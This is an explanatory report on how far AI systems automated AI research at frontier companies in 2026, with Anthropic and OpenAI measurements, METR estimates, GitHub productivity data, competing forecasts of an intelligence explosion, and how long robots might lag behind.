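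Davidson's best guess was that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which corresponds to a ceiling of 32 times today's pace or higher. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that an explosion would happen despite limited computing. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year and without new hardware.

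### What the companies measured in 2026

AI does a fast-growing share of the work at top companies. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude.

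The 26% does not measure how much faster research became. If that share of the work took no human time and people did everything else as before, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor such measurements.

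OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them without anyone stepping in. In October, the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so the models' share of this improvement is unknown.

The results differ greatly by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a project needs one task of each kind and failures are independent, agents would complete it alone about 20% of the time. Improving the coding would help more than improving the monitoring. Raising the coding success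 rate to 79% would bring the completion rate to 62%, while perfect monitoring would bring it only to 25%.

Some bottlenecks inside OpenAI have already disappeared. Researchers used to bring broken experiments to other teams during regular office hours. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became able to fix such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It thinks computing power may also matter more as other limits ease.

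In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analyzed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This is what one would expect if researchers always have more experiments to run than chips to run them on, but it doesn't show how much the extra experiments were worth.

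Deciding what to try may be another bottleneck. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents at OpenAI wrote between January and August, and researchers there still complained about the agents' judgment in the autumn. The researchers credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

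Anthropic tested judgment more directly by asking whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the person's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude is also getting better at choosing single steps, then, though this is much easier than directing a year of research.

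### How much faster research has become

METR, an outside group, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but there was no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

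This is still better evidence than asking employees how productive they feel. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Previous METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Nobody knows how much more productive researchers must become before progress doubles. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an AI safety researcher disputes Anthropic's view that doubling progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what the company had observed. The researcher guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times.

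In the equal-weights formula, needing 5, 8 or 40 times as much thinking to double output corresponds to elasticities of about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.51. These views therefore differ only slightly in their implied elasticity, which nobody has measured well. METR's later figure fits the lower requirements better. If AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of progress by October, either Anthropic's staff had become enormously more productive or doubling output takes much less than 40 times as much thinking.

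### Far more code, slightly more software

In ordinary programming, gains from AI tools can shrink on the way to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work beside the developer and agents that work alone.

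| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, so more AI output is a very poor replacement for missing human work. Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

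Extra code can also add little value. A reader made this point in a comment on an analysis by Kwa, who works at METR, of what Anthropic's rising code output implies. If programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding can only double the amount of useful code. When code output rises 17-fold, as on GitHub, either each line requires much less of that other work or many of the lines add little.

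These results are observational, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways that matching missed. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only indirectly. The main lesson for AI research is that counting code greatly overstates progress. The human stages that held back releases need not be permanent limits, because AI may learn to review and release software too.

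### Explosive, gradual or limited

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects automated research to cause a fast takeoff. In its original model, AI first matches the best human programmers at a company, then the best researchers, and then far surpasses them, with progress speeding up at each stage. The project estimated that algorithms would improve 5 times as fast as with human work alone once AI could replace all the programmers, and 25 times as fast once it could replace all the researchers.

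The model estimates how long a step takes by dividing the time people would need by the speedup. An advance that would take people alone 20 years would take less than ten months with AI that speeds up research 25-fold. The project includes limits on computing, but it forecasts that AI will get around them partly through better research taste, the skill of choosing the most informative experiments. If the forecast is wrong about taste, a company could automate all its coding and still see only a modest speedup.

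Davidson and Houlden at Forethought made a more moderate forecast in August 2025. They gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

Paul Christiano's view of takeoff implies that research automation should be gradual, with AI that can do part of the work arriving before AI that can do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a similar model, in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by a steady percentage as technology improves. However, the paper is about when AI can replace human thinking, and it leaves out limits on computing for experiments.

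A gradual decline in the human share of research work can still end in very fast progress. Suppose people must do the remaining tasks and AI does the rest instantly. Research can then go twice as fast when the human share is 50%, ten times as fast at 10%, and a hundred times as fast at 1%. If the share halves every year, the pace doubles every year until something else, such as computing power, limits it. Christiano and the AI Futures Project could agree about most of the period and still disagree about how long the last few percent will take.

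The 2026 measurements fit Christiano's expectation that partial automation comes first, but *AI 2027* also predicted this, with AI making algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. An early speedup therefore doesn't show which view is right, and there may be no clear warning before their predictions diverge. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated research.

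Ege Erdil thinks a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, mainly because he expects a shortage of computing power to hold back automated researchers. In a 2024 paper, he and two colleagues found it possible that returns to research are high enough for an explosion, although the evidence was mixed. But progress in software has roughly kept pace with growth in hardware in several fields, as it would if one depended on the other. This is weak evidence of dependence, because rising investment could have driven both.

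If progress kept accelerating while a company's computing power stayed constant, that would count against Erdil's view. Nobody has run that test, because OpenAI's available computing power has grown greatly since 2025, along with its use of agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds the evidence on computing power mixed. It concludes that by September 2026, AI's contribution to research had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

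### How long robots would lag behind

The same disagreement shapes what people expect for robots. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI designs robots and the factories to make them, and industry produces the robots in large numbers within about a year. Forethought's researchers have described a slower first stage in which AI directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person how to assemble a machine, until there are enough robots to do the physical work.

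Christiano's forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one leaves less room for a long delay before robots spread. Output could hardly double that fast if machines did only office work, so robots or workers directed by AI would probably have to spread while AI was still improving. Erdil expects better AI, more chips and the automation of physical work to advance together over decades, without a separate software explosion for robots to lag behind.

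The elasticity question also applies to robot research, with physical trials in place of computing. Some trials go faster with more machines. If a control program needs 100,000 hours of practice, a thousand robots working around the clock can supply them in just over four days. Testing whether a new finger tendon survives 5,000 hours of use takes about seven months, even with a million robots, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear it out faster. Automated researchers would therefore probably improve control software for existing robots well before they could supply durable new hands.

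A software explosion could still shorten the wait. At the pace of improvement Andrej Karpathy remembered from Tesla, Figure's robots would need three to four and a half years to clear a room of toys 99% of the time. If automated research fitted three years of progress into one, and practice with real robots kept up, they would need 12 to 18 months. Makers would still have to build the robots and persuade customers to install them.
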